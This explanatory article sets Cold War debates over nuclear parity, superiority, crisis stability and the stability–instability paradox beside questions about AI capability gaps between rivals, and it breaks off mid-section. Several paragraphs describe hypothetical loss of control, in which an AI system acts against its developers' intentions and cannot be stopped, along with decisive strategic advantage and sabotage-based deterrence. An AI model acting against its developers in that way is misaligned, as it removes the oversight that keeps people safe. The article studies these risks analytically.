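# Nuclear parity, nuclear superiority and what they suggest about AI capability gaps

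## What do nuclear parity, nuclear superiority and an AI capability gap mean?

Nuclear parity is rough equality between two rivals' nuclear forces, usually in their long-range weapons. Nuclear superiority is a lead large enough that the leading state expects to fare better in a war or a crisis. During the Cold War, strategists disagreed about which made war less likely. Some thought peace was safest when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, while others thought it was safest when one country was clearly ahead, and preferred that it be their own.

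Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted this argument. An AI capability gap is the distance between the leader's most capable AI and its rival's, often expressed as the number of months the rival would need to catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, some of which concern competition between the United States and China. The question carried over from the nuclear debate is whether the danger rises or falls if the side that is behind (the laggard) catches up, either by its own effort or because the leader shares its technology.

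### The vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the act could gain. West Berlin, for example, lay deep in Soviet-controlled territory, and Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both recognised that conventional forces alone could not hold it. They relied mainly on the threat of nuclear use to keep the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, from carrying out his threats against the city, as the historian Francis Gavin explains in his chapter of Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*. Strategists call a threat made on an ally's behalf extended deterrence. Such a threat is harder to believe than one made in self-defence, because the state making it must risk its own cities to protect another country's.

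A threat to retaliate is weak if the enemy can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. A first strike is an attack that tries to destroy those weapons, for instance by hitting bomber bases with missiles while the bombers are still on the ground. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The US Air Force kept about a third of its strategic bombers on fifteen-minute alert until the early 1990s to maintain some of this capability. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the plan, which was for the crews to be in the air before the first explosions destroyed their base. Missile submarines also provide second-strike capability, because they are hard for an enemy to find and attack.

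Counterforce means targeting the enemy's weapons and command systems, such as missile silos, rather than its cities. Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting the enemy's weapons, or protecting the population with measures such as shelters, to reduce the harm the enemy could do. Counterforce weapons also limit damage if they hit the enemy's weapons before launch. This is awkward because a state would want largely the same forces to start a war as to limit damage in one that had already begun.

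Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Two countries that park all their bombers on a few known airfields have almost none, because the side that attacks first can destroy the other's bombers and keep its own. There is a good deal of crisis stability when both countries keep their missiles on hidden submarines.

### The American and Soviet arsenals

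The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union then spent many years building up its arsenal.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio, US to Soviet | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 to 1 | First Soviet test |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 to 1 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | 1.8 to 1 | First treaties limiting long-range missiles and missile defences |
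| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 | 1 to 1.9 | World total peaks at about 70,000 |

The American column is official. Its 1949 figure comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the rest come from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Moscow has released very little, so the Soviet column uses estimates by two independent analysts, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which appear in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The last estimate probably overstates the Soviet arsenal relative to the American one. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) lists 4,277 Soviet warheads in 1986 as intact but inactive. Without them the total is about 40,700, which is a fairer comparison because the American count also leaves out warheads awaiting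 dismantlement.

In October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, only the United States had what Norris calls mature nuclear forces. The American nuclear stockpile then stayed roughly level for a decade while the Soviet one more than quadrupled. In 1972 the two sides signed SALT I, which capped long-range missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. Under the second treaty, each government agreed to leave most of its own population exposed. By count, the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in 1978.

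Gavin (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Bomb* that the United States accepted numerical parity with the Soviet Union only reluctantly, when the Vietnam War and a tight budget left it little choice, and kept seeking an advantage in quality. It spent heavily on accurate missiles, submarine tracking and intelligence about Soviet forces, which suggests that it had not fully accepted parity.

The United States still had nearly twice as many warheads around 1972, when parity is said to have arrived. Negotiators were comparing long-range missiles and bombers, but the totals in the table include all other nuclear weapons too. Even a warhead for the Davy Crockett, a launcher that soldiers could fire from a jeep or a tripod with a range of four kilometres at most, counts as much in those totals as one that can cross an ocean. Warhead counts also don't track explosive power. Between 1962 and 1986 the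 number of American warheads fell by about 9 percent, while their combined yield fell by 58 percent, from 12,825 megatons to 5,415, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. A claim of parity therefore has to specify what is equal, and the number of warheads may be the wrong measure anyway if the purpose is to avoid a war.

### Equal numbers, mutual vulnerability and primacy

People often use "parity" and "mutual assured destruction" as if they meant the same thing. An invented example pulls them apart.

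Nuclear parity can be very dangerous. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos at known locations. Each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. The forces are exactly equal, yet whichever side fires first can use 67 missiles to destroy all 100 of the other's and have 33 left against a disarmed enemy. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a strong reason to shoot first, and knowing that the other has the same reason gives it another.

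If each side now moves ten of its missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, the count is still 100 against 100, but a first strike leaves the victim with 30 warheads, enough to destroy 30 cities. Neither side can attack without losing that many. This condition, in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked first, is called mutual vulnerability, and it is what strategists mean by mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It does not require equal numbers. If one side had 1,000 missiles and the other kept its original 100, the smaller state would still have its 30 warheads at sea.

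Finally, suppose the larger state learns to track those submarines and sink them all at once. It now has nuclear primacy, meaning it can destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike and escape devastating retaliation. It gained primacy through better sonar, without adding warheads to its ten-to-one lead, which had not been enough on its own.

Superiority is the vaguest of these terms because its meaning depends on what the leading state expects to gain from its lead. Gavin describes the nuclear-revolution school, whose scholars think superiority is useless once both sides can retaliate. They argue that a handful of weapons that can survive an attack gives a state nearly all the safety nuclear weapons can provide, and that ten thousand more add expense but little safety. Their opponents think a lead can still matter in a crisis, even between two countries that could destroy each other.

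China is the usual real-world example of how far warhead numbers and vulnerability can diverge. It tested its first bomb in 1964, and by 1985 it had at most about 151 warheads, according to Fravel and Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010). The United States had 23,368. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who led China for most of this period, do not seem to have minded. Fravel and Medeiros argue that both men saw no point in matching the superpowers because they believed a small number of survivable weapons would be enough to do an attacker unacceptable damage, an idea the paper calls assured retaliation.

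For about three decades, China's nuclear missiles were not survivable. Most of them sat in caves, and before a launch their crews had to roll them out, stand them upright and fuel them, which was a long and complicated process. China had no missile that could reach Washington or Moscow until the early 1980s, and by the early 1990s it reportedly had four. Its one missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system to warn of incoming missiles. A well-planned first strike might have destroyed nearly all of its weapons. Early China shows that a government can feel tolerably safe with a small and fragile arsenal, but it is poor evidence that such an arsenal amounts to a second-strike capability. Still, an attacker could never have been certain of destroying every weapon, and perhaps that doubt was enough to deter an attack.

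The later Chinese force is a better example. From the mid-1990s China worked to make its weapons harder to destroy, and it later deployed long-range missiles on trucks, which an attacker has to find before it can hit them. In 2013 it had roughly 250 warheads, against about 4,650 in the American military stockpile and 4,480 in the Russian. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, judged that this was ample to inflict enormous destruction, but they were judging the whole arsenal, not what might survive a first strike. The Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* reports that Chinese analysts have feared that advances in American forces could undermine China's ability to retaliate, even if neither side's number of warheads changed.

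The same brief predicted that China would expand its arsenal only modestly, but the arsenal has grown faster than that. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate the stockpile at about 620 warheads and call it the fastest-growing in the world, but they find no evidence that the growth will bring parity with the United States. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection that the Pentagon made in 2022 and has since stopped repeating, would be less than half of the current American stockpile. However, a state can make its retaliation much more certain long before it reaches parity.

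### An AI lead and two kinds of danger

Months are an unusual unit for a military lead. A warhead count measures what each side could fire today, while a six-month gap in AI measures how long the laggard must wait for what the leader has now. It doesn't show what the leader could do in the meantime. If AI improves slowly, the leader may be able to do very little. If AI improves fast enough, the leader might use those six months to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers think this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals whatever they did.

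Primacy is the nuclear idea closest to a decisive strategic advantage, but it is much narrower. It is the ability to disarm a rival's nuclear forces, while a state with a decisive strategic advantage could get its way against everyone, by any means its AI made available, and might keep that position permanently. Unlike a warhead, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Hatz finds that this is why scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole.

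The distinction between equality and vulnerability does apply to AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), one proposal in Hatz's review, states would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. A country whose AI is well behind the leader's could in principle make that threat, provided it could reach the leader's data centres. The two countries would then be mutually vulnerable without parity, as in the submarine example.

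So far "danger" has meant war between the rivals. The leader might attack the laggard, or coerce it until it fights, because the leader expects to win. The laggard might attack because it expects to lose everything if it waits. AI adds a second danger, a disaster caused by the technology itself that harms both sides, regardless of who was ahead. Its main form is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

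Nuclear weapons carried only a faint version of this risk. American bombers once patrolled near the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons on board, and the Air Force ended the practice in 1968 after two serious accidents, in Spain and Greenland. But for a catastrophe on the scale of a war, somebody had to launch a weapon, on purpose or by mistake. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could cause one without any such act, and the harm might not stay in the country that built it.

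A change in the gap can reduce the danger of a deliberate attack while increasing the danger from rushed development, or the reverse. Two nearly equal rivals may each hesitate to attack, but each may also cut its safety testing short for fear that the other will get there first. Hatz reports a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Some strategists credit parity with preventing open war between the Cold War powers. Both claims can be true, because the strategists are concerned with deliberate attack and the model covers the risks that competitors take when they hurry.

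## Why did many strategists think mutual vulnerability keeps the peace?

The argument began within months of the first atomic bombs. In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner speculated that governments and peoples might become determined to avoid war if everyone recognised that it might bring nuclear strikes, according to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of later writing on the subject. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars, but from now on had to be to avert them. No defence could stop enough of the bombs, so a state could protect its cities only by deterring attack. The Virginia Quarterly Review traces the doctrine of mutual assured destruction to this line of thought.

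### Retaliation is not automatic

By the late 1950s many people thought that peace would follow from both sides having the bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) counted Winston Churchill and the leaders of both American parties among those who expected this peace. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, thought their view was much too complacent.

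Wohlstetter criticized several writers, including the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that only a madman would attack even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive any explosion that didn't leave them inside the crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack of that size.

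Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force also had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the enemy's defences and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. If a weapon had a 70 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, only about 12 percent of the force would get through. Missile submarines were good at surviving, but an enemy could jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that would send the order. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, and that strong shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60.

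He complained that Washington had responded to *Sputnik*, the Soviet satellite of 1957, by trying to match Soviet rockets. Matching them did nothing to ensure that American forces would survive, because one old bomb could destroy many new aircraft on the ground. It was also impractical to keep adding bases, since a bomber squadron that cost about half a billion dollars over five years might be lost to missiles costing a tenth as much.

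Wohlstetter's fears for the early 1960s now look exaggerated, since in 1962 the Soviet Union had only about an eighth as many warheads as the United States. But his main point does not depend on that forecast. Both sides have to build and maintain mutual vulnerability, and it can lapse if either side's forces become easy to destroy.

### The fear of being struck first

Vulnerable forces also create a danger that has nothing to do with ambition. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed it in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

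Some arithmetic shows when this fear is strong enough to start a war. Suppose a side suffers no harm in peace, harm *a* in a war it starts, and harm *b* in a war the enemy starts. Normally *b* is larger than *a*, because an enemy that strikes first can use its whole force. If the chance that the enemy will strike is *p*, waiting leads to an average harm of *p* × *b*, while striking leads to harm *a* for certain. Striking is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

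A government has less reason to strike first when both sides' weapons can survive an attack. Suppose being struck first would do a country 100 units of harm. If both sides have secure forces, starting a war would do it 90 units of harm, because the enemy could still retaliate with most of its weapons. The government would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming before it gained anything by attacking first. If both sides instead keep their weapons on exposed airfields, a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's force, so starting the war would do only 20 units of harm and the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

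Daniel Ellsberg, who also worked at RAND, derived the same threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and named it the "critical risk". He pointed out that every warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs of attack. If a radar report suggests a 30 percent chance that bombers are coming, a government with a threshold of 90 percent can wait for better information, but one with a threshold of 20 percent has a reason to launch. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted strategic forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at a false alarm.

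The security of Soviet forces, rather than American ones, keeps *a* high for the United States. Each country therefore has an interest in its enemy's weapons being hard to destroy. Schelling accepted this. He suggested that Americans should perhaps find missile submarines reassuring even in Soviet hands, and that the US Navy should search hard for ways to detect them while hoping that no such way existed.

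Some additions to an arsenal make its owner less safe. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. A well-planned Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, so they would barely increase Soviet losses if the Soviet Union attacked first, but they could do a great deal of damage if the United States did. Suppose the Soviet Union would lose 60 units in a war if it struck first and 100 if it were struck first, and the missiles raised the second figure to 120. Striking first would then minimize expected Soviet losses once the chance of an American attack passed 50 percent, instead of 60 percent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, because the missiles would be useful mainly in a first strike. Ellsberg preferred submarines, protected silos and bombers kept in the air, which would make retaliation more certain without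 adding much to an American first strike.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that peace always has a value of 0, which Wohlstetter thought was wrong. A Soviet government that was losing a war on its borders, or that feared revolts spreading from its satellites, might think it stood to lose a great deal even if peace held. If peace means a loss of 50, striking is the better choice when *p* is greater than (*a* − 50)/(*b* − 50). For secure forces, the threshold falls from 90 percent to 80 percent. For vulnerable forces, it falls below zero, so striking is the better choice even if the enemy would never have struck. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Its leaders might accept a smaller loss to escape a disaster.

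The arithmetic also assumes that each country has a single decision-maker, who knows how bad both outcomes would be and chooses between an all-out attack and no attack. It treats striking as equally bad whether or not the enemy was about to fire. Real governments can make limited attacks, misjudge the outcomes or lose control of their own officers. Ellsberg described his framework as a way to ask useful questions and did not expect it to answer them.

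The biggest omission is that *p* stays fixed, while in the burglar story each man's fear increases the other's. Schelling expected to find that two rational players would frighten each other into war by small steps, but in his model fear either made no difference or made war certain. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally, and in his example the threshold for attacking out of fear was 50 percent. When both chances were 20 percent, neither player attacked out of fear, however far they reasoned about each other's reasoning. When one player's chance rose to 80 percent, the other attacked in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacked as well.

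Once Schelling added imperfect warning systems to his model, each side's fear increased the other's. A country can set its system to treat weaker evidence as a sign of attack, so that it misses fewer attacks but has more false alarms. If the enemy seems more dangerous, the country has reason to choose a more sensitive setting. That makes an accidental launch more likely, which gives the enemy a reason to do the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither can see what instructions the other has given its officers. A country whose forces can survive a first strike has less need for a sensitive setting.

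### How many weapons are enough?

If the aim is for enough weapons to survive an attack, counting each side's weapons is a poor way to compare their arsenals. Schelling observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. He also found that cutting both arsenals could be dangerous. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile the attacker fires has a 50 percent chance of destroying one of that country's missiles.

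| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 1/2 | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Just over 3/4 | Just over 800 |
| 800 | Just over 7/8 | Just over 2,400 |

If each side has 200 missiles, a small amount of cheating could give one side a disarming first strike, whereas at 800 each the cheater would have to triple its force. Schelling warned that this reasoning was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. The reasoning also depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If each carries three, as in the earlier example of 100 missiles against 100, larger equal forces may be no safer than small ones.

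The official American standard for retaliation was vague at first. In a 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy, President Kennedy asked for forces that could survive a first strike and inflict "unacceptable losses". In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested that the ability to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By the late 1960s he had lowered this to between a fifth and a quarter of the population, or roughly 50 to 60 million people, and half of industry. He called the ability to do this after absorbing a first strike "assured destruction".

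Both pairs of numbers were far above Soviet losses in the Second World War, which partly met Wohlstetter's worry, though neither seems to be a finding about what Soviet leaders feared. They also gave planners a point at which to stop adding weapons. The standard depended on Soviet weapons only to the extent that they could destroy or intercept American ones, so a larger Soviet arsenal was not in itself a reason to build a larger American one.

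The political scientist Robert Jervis's central argument in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) was that a larger nuclear arsenal, unlike a larger army in the past, cannot conquer a neighbour or protect a country's own people if the enemy can still destroy its cities. The ability to retaliate is "an absolute, not a relative, one", and both sides can have it at once. Before nuclear weapons, an army big enough to protect a country was usually big enough to threaten its neighbours, who then armed in turn. Jervis thought mutual vulnerability weakened this cycle, because a country that could already retaliate did not need to respond when its rival bought more weapons.

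Jervis's opponents worried that the Soviet Union might use 200 missiles, carrying 2,000 warheads, to destroy most of America's land-based missiles. Jervis argued that the resulting advantage in missiles would not save any Soviet cities, because the remaining American weapons could still destroy them. The United States might even choose not to retaliate, and keep the threat to those cities in reserve. The Soviet Union could turn its advantage into a victory only if the United States kept sparing Soviet cities until it had almost nothing left to attack them with. Jervis thought such a war was too unlikely to justify spending large sums on preparing for it. He also thought that leaders who expected any nuclear war to destroy their country would have no reason to strike first, even if many of their missiles were vulnerable. In the arithmetic above, *a* would be close to *b* whatever happened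 to the land-based missiles.

Critics objected that Soviet generals did not believe mutual vulnerability kept the peace and were preparing to fight and win. Jervis accepted that the generals wanted to do as well as possible if war came, but compared them to motorists who buy a lot of insurance, which does not usually mean they plan to drive recklessly. American generals planned in much the same way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, assured destruction became only one of several options in American planning as weapons grew more accurate. Officials who disagreed with Jervis also had arguments for superiority that did not depend on the generals' professional caution.

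### Missile defence and the agreements of 1972

Schelling compared mutual vulnerability to the old practice of exchanging hostages to guarantee a promise, with each country's population as the hostage. His reasoning suggests that even defending cities against missiles could be an aggressive act, because a country that can protect its population has less to lose by attacking.

Suppose a country has interceptors that can stop 80 warheads. If the enemy attacks first with 1,000, 920 get through. If the country attacks first and leaves the enemy with 100, only 20 get through. The interceptors therefore help far more when the country strikes first, so they lower *a* sharply and leave *b* almost unchanged. If *a* falls from 90 to 40, the threshold for striking falls from 90 percent to 40 percent. A rival cannot be sure how the country means to use its interceptors, so it has reason to build more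 missiles and prepare to launch them sooner.

Defending weapons, unlike defending cities, strengthens deterrence. Schelling thought an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb was discouraging, but that a system able to save a good part of the bomber force might be enough for deterrence.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits this reasoning closely. It barred both countries from defending their national territory but allowed each two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. One site could protect the capital, which housed the people who would order retaliation, and the other a field of missile silos. SALT I, signed on the same day in May 1972, fits less well because it did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry, which was a serious gap by the logic of crisis stability. Its five-year cap on launchers also left the Soviet Union with more of them than the United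 States, but that should not matter if a country needs only enough weapons to retaliate.

The agreements don't prove that the governments had come to believe in mutual vulnerability. President Nixon signed both, but *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes the historian James Cameron's judgement that Nixon hated the idea and thought it defeatist and naïve. It also quotes another historian, who argues that American leaders used arms control to restrain the Soviet Union where it was strong, while they kept seeking better weapons themselves. Such selfish motives are consistent with Schelling's reasoning. In a 1960 essay, which *Dædalus* reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), he presented cooperation with an enemy as a way to improve one's own military position.

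### Safe at the top, free to fight below?

The main objection to relying on mutual vulnerability is that if neither side will ever start a nuclear war, each may feel free to start a smaller one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1965, and it became known as the stability–instability paradox. During the Cold War it applied most obviously to Europe, which relied on American extended deterrence. A Soviet leader who doubted that an American president would start a nuclear war over West Germany might conclude that the nuclear stalemate had made an invasion safe.

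In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis listed some evidence for the objection. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border although both countries had nuclear weapons. In 1973 Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights. Some observers also thought the nuclear stalemate had made the Soviet Union bolder in Africa.

He replied that nobody can be sure a small war will stay small. Frightened commanders, broken communications or plain mistakes could start a nuclear war that no leader chose. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error, and Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody who "doesn't get the word". Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh a local gain. If a border province is worth 5 on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, seizing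 it stops being worthwhile once the chance of escalation reaches about 5 percent. Jervis cited a study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that states almost never challenged deterrence unless they believed they could calculate and control the risks, a belief that nuclear weapons make harder to hold.

This reply works only if an all-out war really could start by accident, so restraining small wars this way means accepting some risk of an all-out one. *Just Like Yesterday* points out that war also becomes more likely if both sides try to win a crisis by showing that they will run greater risks. Making nuclear forces perfectly safe from accidents would remove this danger but would also make the stability–instability paradox worse.

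How much weight to give the paradox therefore depends on how well leaders can control a war once it has begun. Jervis thought they would have poor control and knew this, while those who wanted more flexible nuclear options tended to assume that orders would arrive and that each side would understand the other's signals. The Cold War record fits Jervis's view better in Europe, where the stakes were highest and the Soviet Union never invaded the West. It fits his opponents' view better on the edges of the superpowers' influence, where there was fighting in many places.

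John Mueller, another political scientist, doubted that nuclear weapons were responsible even for that. He argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the growing destructiveness of conventional war would have kept the superpowers from fighting without them. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The first may be more frightening, but few people who enjoy life would try either. Jervis answered that countries can hope to win a conventional war, sometimes quickly and with light losses, as Germany did in 1940. The Allies survived the Second World War, and so did most people in the countries that lost it.

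There was only one Cold War, so neither man could show what would have happened without the bomb. Still, the four books discussed in *Just Like Yesterday* concede that mutual vulnerability makes a major war between nuclear-armed states less likely, even though they all dispute the claim that it ends serious competition and some doubt that it lasts.

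## Why did others think superiority deters better?

Under mutual vulnerability, a country's threat to retaliate is most believable when it is a response to an attack on the country itself. Extended deterrence, in which the United States also threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend its allies, was harder to make believable. If Soviet armies invaded West Germany and began to win, Washington would have to start a nuclear war or accept defeat. Supporters of superiority thought a threat to start that war was believable only if the United States could limit the damage to itself.

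### Who has to escalate first?

Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, believed American nuclear superiority was why Moscow never pushed the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba past a certain point. In testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he said that for about 25 years after the Second World War, the Soviet Union had the stronger ground forces in Europe and Asia, while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. American forces could have disarmed the Soviet Union, or at least reduced its retaliation to a tolerable level, and still had many weapons left.

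On this view, parity put the United States at a disadvantage, because it had used its nuclear lead to make up for having smaller armies than the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* adds that the United States would very probably have to escalate first, after a local defeat in Western Europe or the Persian Gulf, and that the president would then have to ask, "Am I deterred?"

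This put Kissinger at odds with Schelling, who had suggested that Americans should perhaps welcome secure Soviet weapons. Kissinger told the senators that he was worried by the growing security of Soviet land-based missiles as well as the growing vulnerability of American ones. A secure Soviet arsenal makes a surprise attack on the United States less likely, which was Schelling's concern, but it also makes an American threat to escalate on behalf of Germany harder to believe, which was Kissinger's.

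Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, had built much of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) around this distinction. He thought deterring an attack on the United States required forces that could survive and retaliate. Deterring an invasion of Western Europe required more, because the United States had to be able to start a nuclear war and survive it as a functioning country. Kahn asked Americans how many deaths their country should accept to keep its promise to Europe, and they generally answered between 10 million and 60 million. If those answers were sincere, shelters and counterforce weapons that cut the expected toll from 100 million to 40 million could turn an empty threat into one a president might carry out.

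Kahn became notorious for a table of what he called tragic but distinguishable outcomes, which ranged from 2 million dead and one year of recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. The case for superiority depends on leaders making similar distinctions. If they regard 20 million deaths and 100 million deaths as the same catastrophe, damage limitation may save lives in a war but cannot make a threat more believable beforehand.

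### Nitze and the balance after an exchange

By the mid-1970s some Americans feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring the advantage the United States had lost. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the sequence he had in mind. The Soviet Union shelters or evacuates its city dwellers and then fires at American land-based missiles, sparing American cities as far as it can. The president can still use submarines and bombers against Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union has enough weapons left to destroy American cities in reply, so surrendering instead would save perhaps 100 million American lives.

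Nitze compared what the two sides would have left after an exchange of counterforce strikes. Suppose each side starts with 2,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union fires 600 to destroy American missiles carrying 1,000. The Soviet Union now leads by 1,400 to 1,000. If the American president then fires at the remaining Soviet missiles, and they are better protected than the American ones were, the gap widens further.

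Nitze thought it extremely unlikely that a president would surrender. He worried about a Cuban missile crisis in reverse, in which an American president saw how a war would end and backed down, as Khrushchev had in 1962. Soviet leaders who expected this would take more risks everywhere. Jervis replied that such a war was too improbable to prepare for, but that doesn't address the part of Nitze's argument about how leaders behave in a crisis when no one fires.

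Jervis's other reply, that the surviving American weapons could still destroy Soviet cities, is more damaging, but Nitze had an answer. In July 1976 he and other advisers met Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, and Nitze cited a study of what American retaliation could achieve by the mid-1980s. It put Soviet deaths at only 4.5 percent of the population, or about 11 million people. That is roughly half of Soviet losses in the Second World War and far below McNamara's minimum of a fifth of the population.

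The other advisers, including Harold Brown and Cyrus Vance, objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. They seem to have been right. Emptying the Soviet Union's cities would have taken days, and the United States would probably have noticed and moved more bombers and submarines to safety. American planners could also have changed their targets.

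Nitze's remedy was modest compared with his diagnosis. He wanted to build many cheap shelters and move a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to hit. This would make American retaliation more secure, which Wohlstetter and Schelling also wanted, without threatening Soviet missiles. *The Nitze Scenario* nevertheless describes him as convinced that the world was more stable when the United States was ahead, and suggests he may have confused stability in general with stability for his own country.

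### Planning to win, and planning to deny a win

Colin Gray and Keith Payne, two American strategists, wanted more than secure retaliation. *Victory is Possible* (Gray and Payne, 1980) urged the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery" (quoted by the Stimson Center). According to another Stimson Center commentary, they thought that a good offensive strategy combined with defences at home should hold American casualties to about 20 million, or about one American in eleven, and that this would make American threats more credible. They did not want a war, but they thought an enemy would not believe a threat to start one unless the country making it had some idea of how it would survive.

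Beres (1983) answered in *Victory Is Not Possible* that American plans for fighting a nuclear war were unlikely to deter Soviet leaders any better than the existing strategy did, and that people who talked of victory ignored the medical evidence about death, injury and disease. The estimate of 20 million deaths also depended on counterforce strikes, interceptors and shelters working together on the first attempt, in conditions nobody could rehearse. *Protracted Nuclear War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a far higher estimate by Brown, who thought a nuclear war could kill over 100 million Americans, as many Soviet citizens and as many people in Europe.

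Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had been one of the advisers who rejected Nitze's figures in 1976. Yet in July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which set out what Brown called a countervailing strategy. It was meant to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war of any size, even by their own definition of winning, but it did not require the United States to be able to win one. American planners would target what they believed those leaders valued most, including their armed forces and means of political control, and would prepare limited strikes as well as an all-out one. This was a milder answer to Nitze's fear than Gray and Payne's, although it called for many of the same accurate weapons.

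Jervis attacked the strategy in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He thought its designers were treating nuclear war like conventional war, although destroying the enemy's missiles protects nobody while both populations remain exposed. He also argued that a country doesn't need to match its enemy at every level of violence, because leaders hold back for fear that any fighting will get out of control. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, a critique of an earlier American plan for limited strikes, reported calculations that any counterforce strike large enough to matter militarily would cause devastating casualties. An enemy that had just lost millions of people might not recognise the attack as limited.

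Even if Jervis is right, superiority could still matter. Perhaps the side that would suffer less from a disaster can tolerate more of the fear of losing control that restrains leaders.

### How much risk will each side run?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig developed this idea in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He explains in Law & Liberty what led him to it. Scholars had long maintained that a small arsenal was enough. They concluded that US policy was illogical because the country had always sought nuclear advantages, but Kroenig suspected that their theory was wrong.

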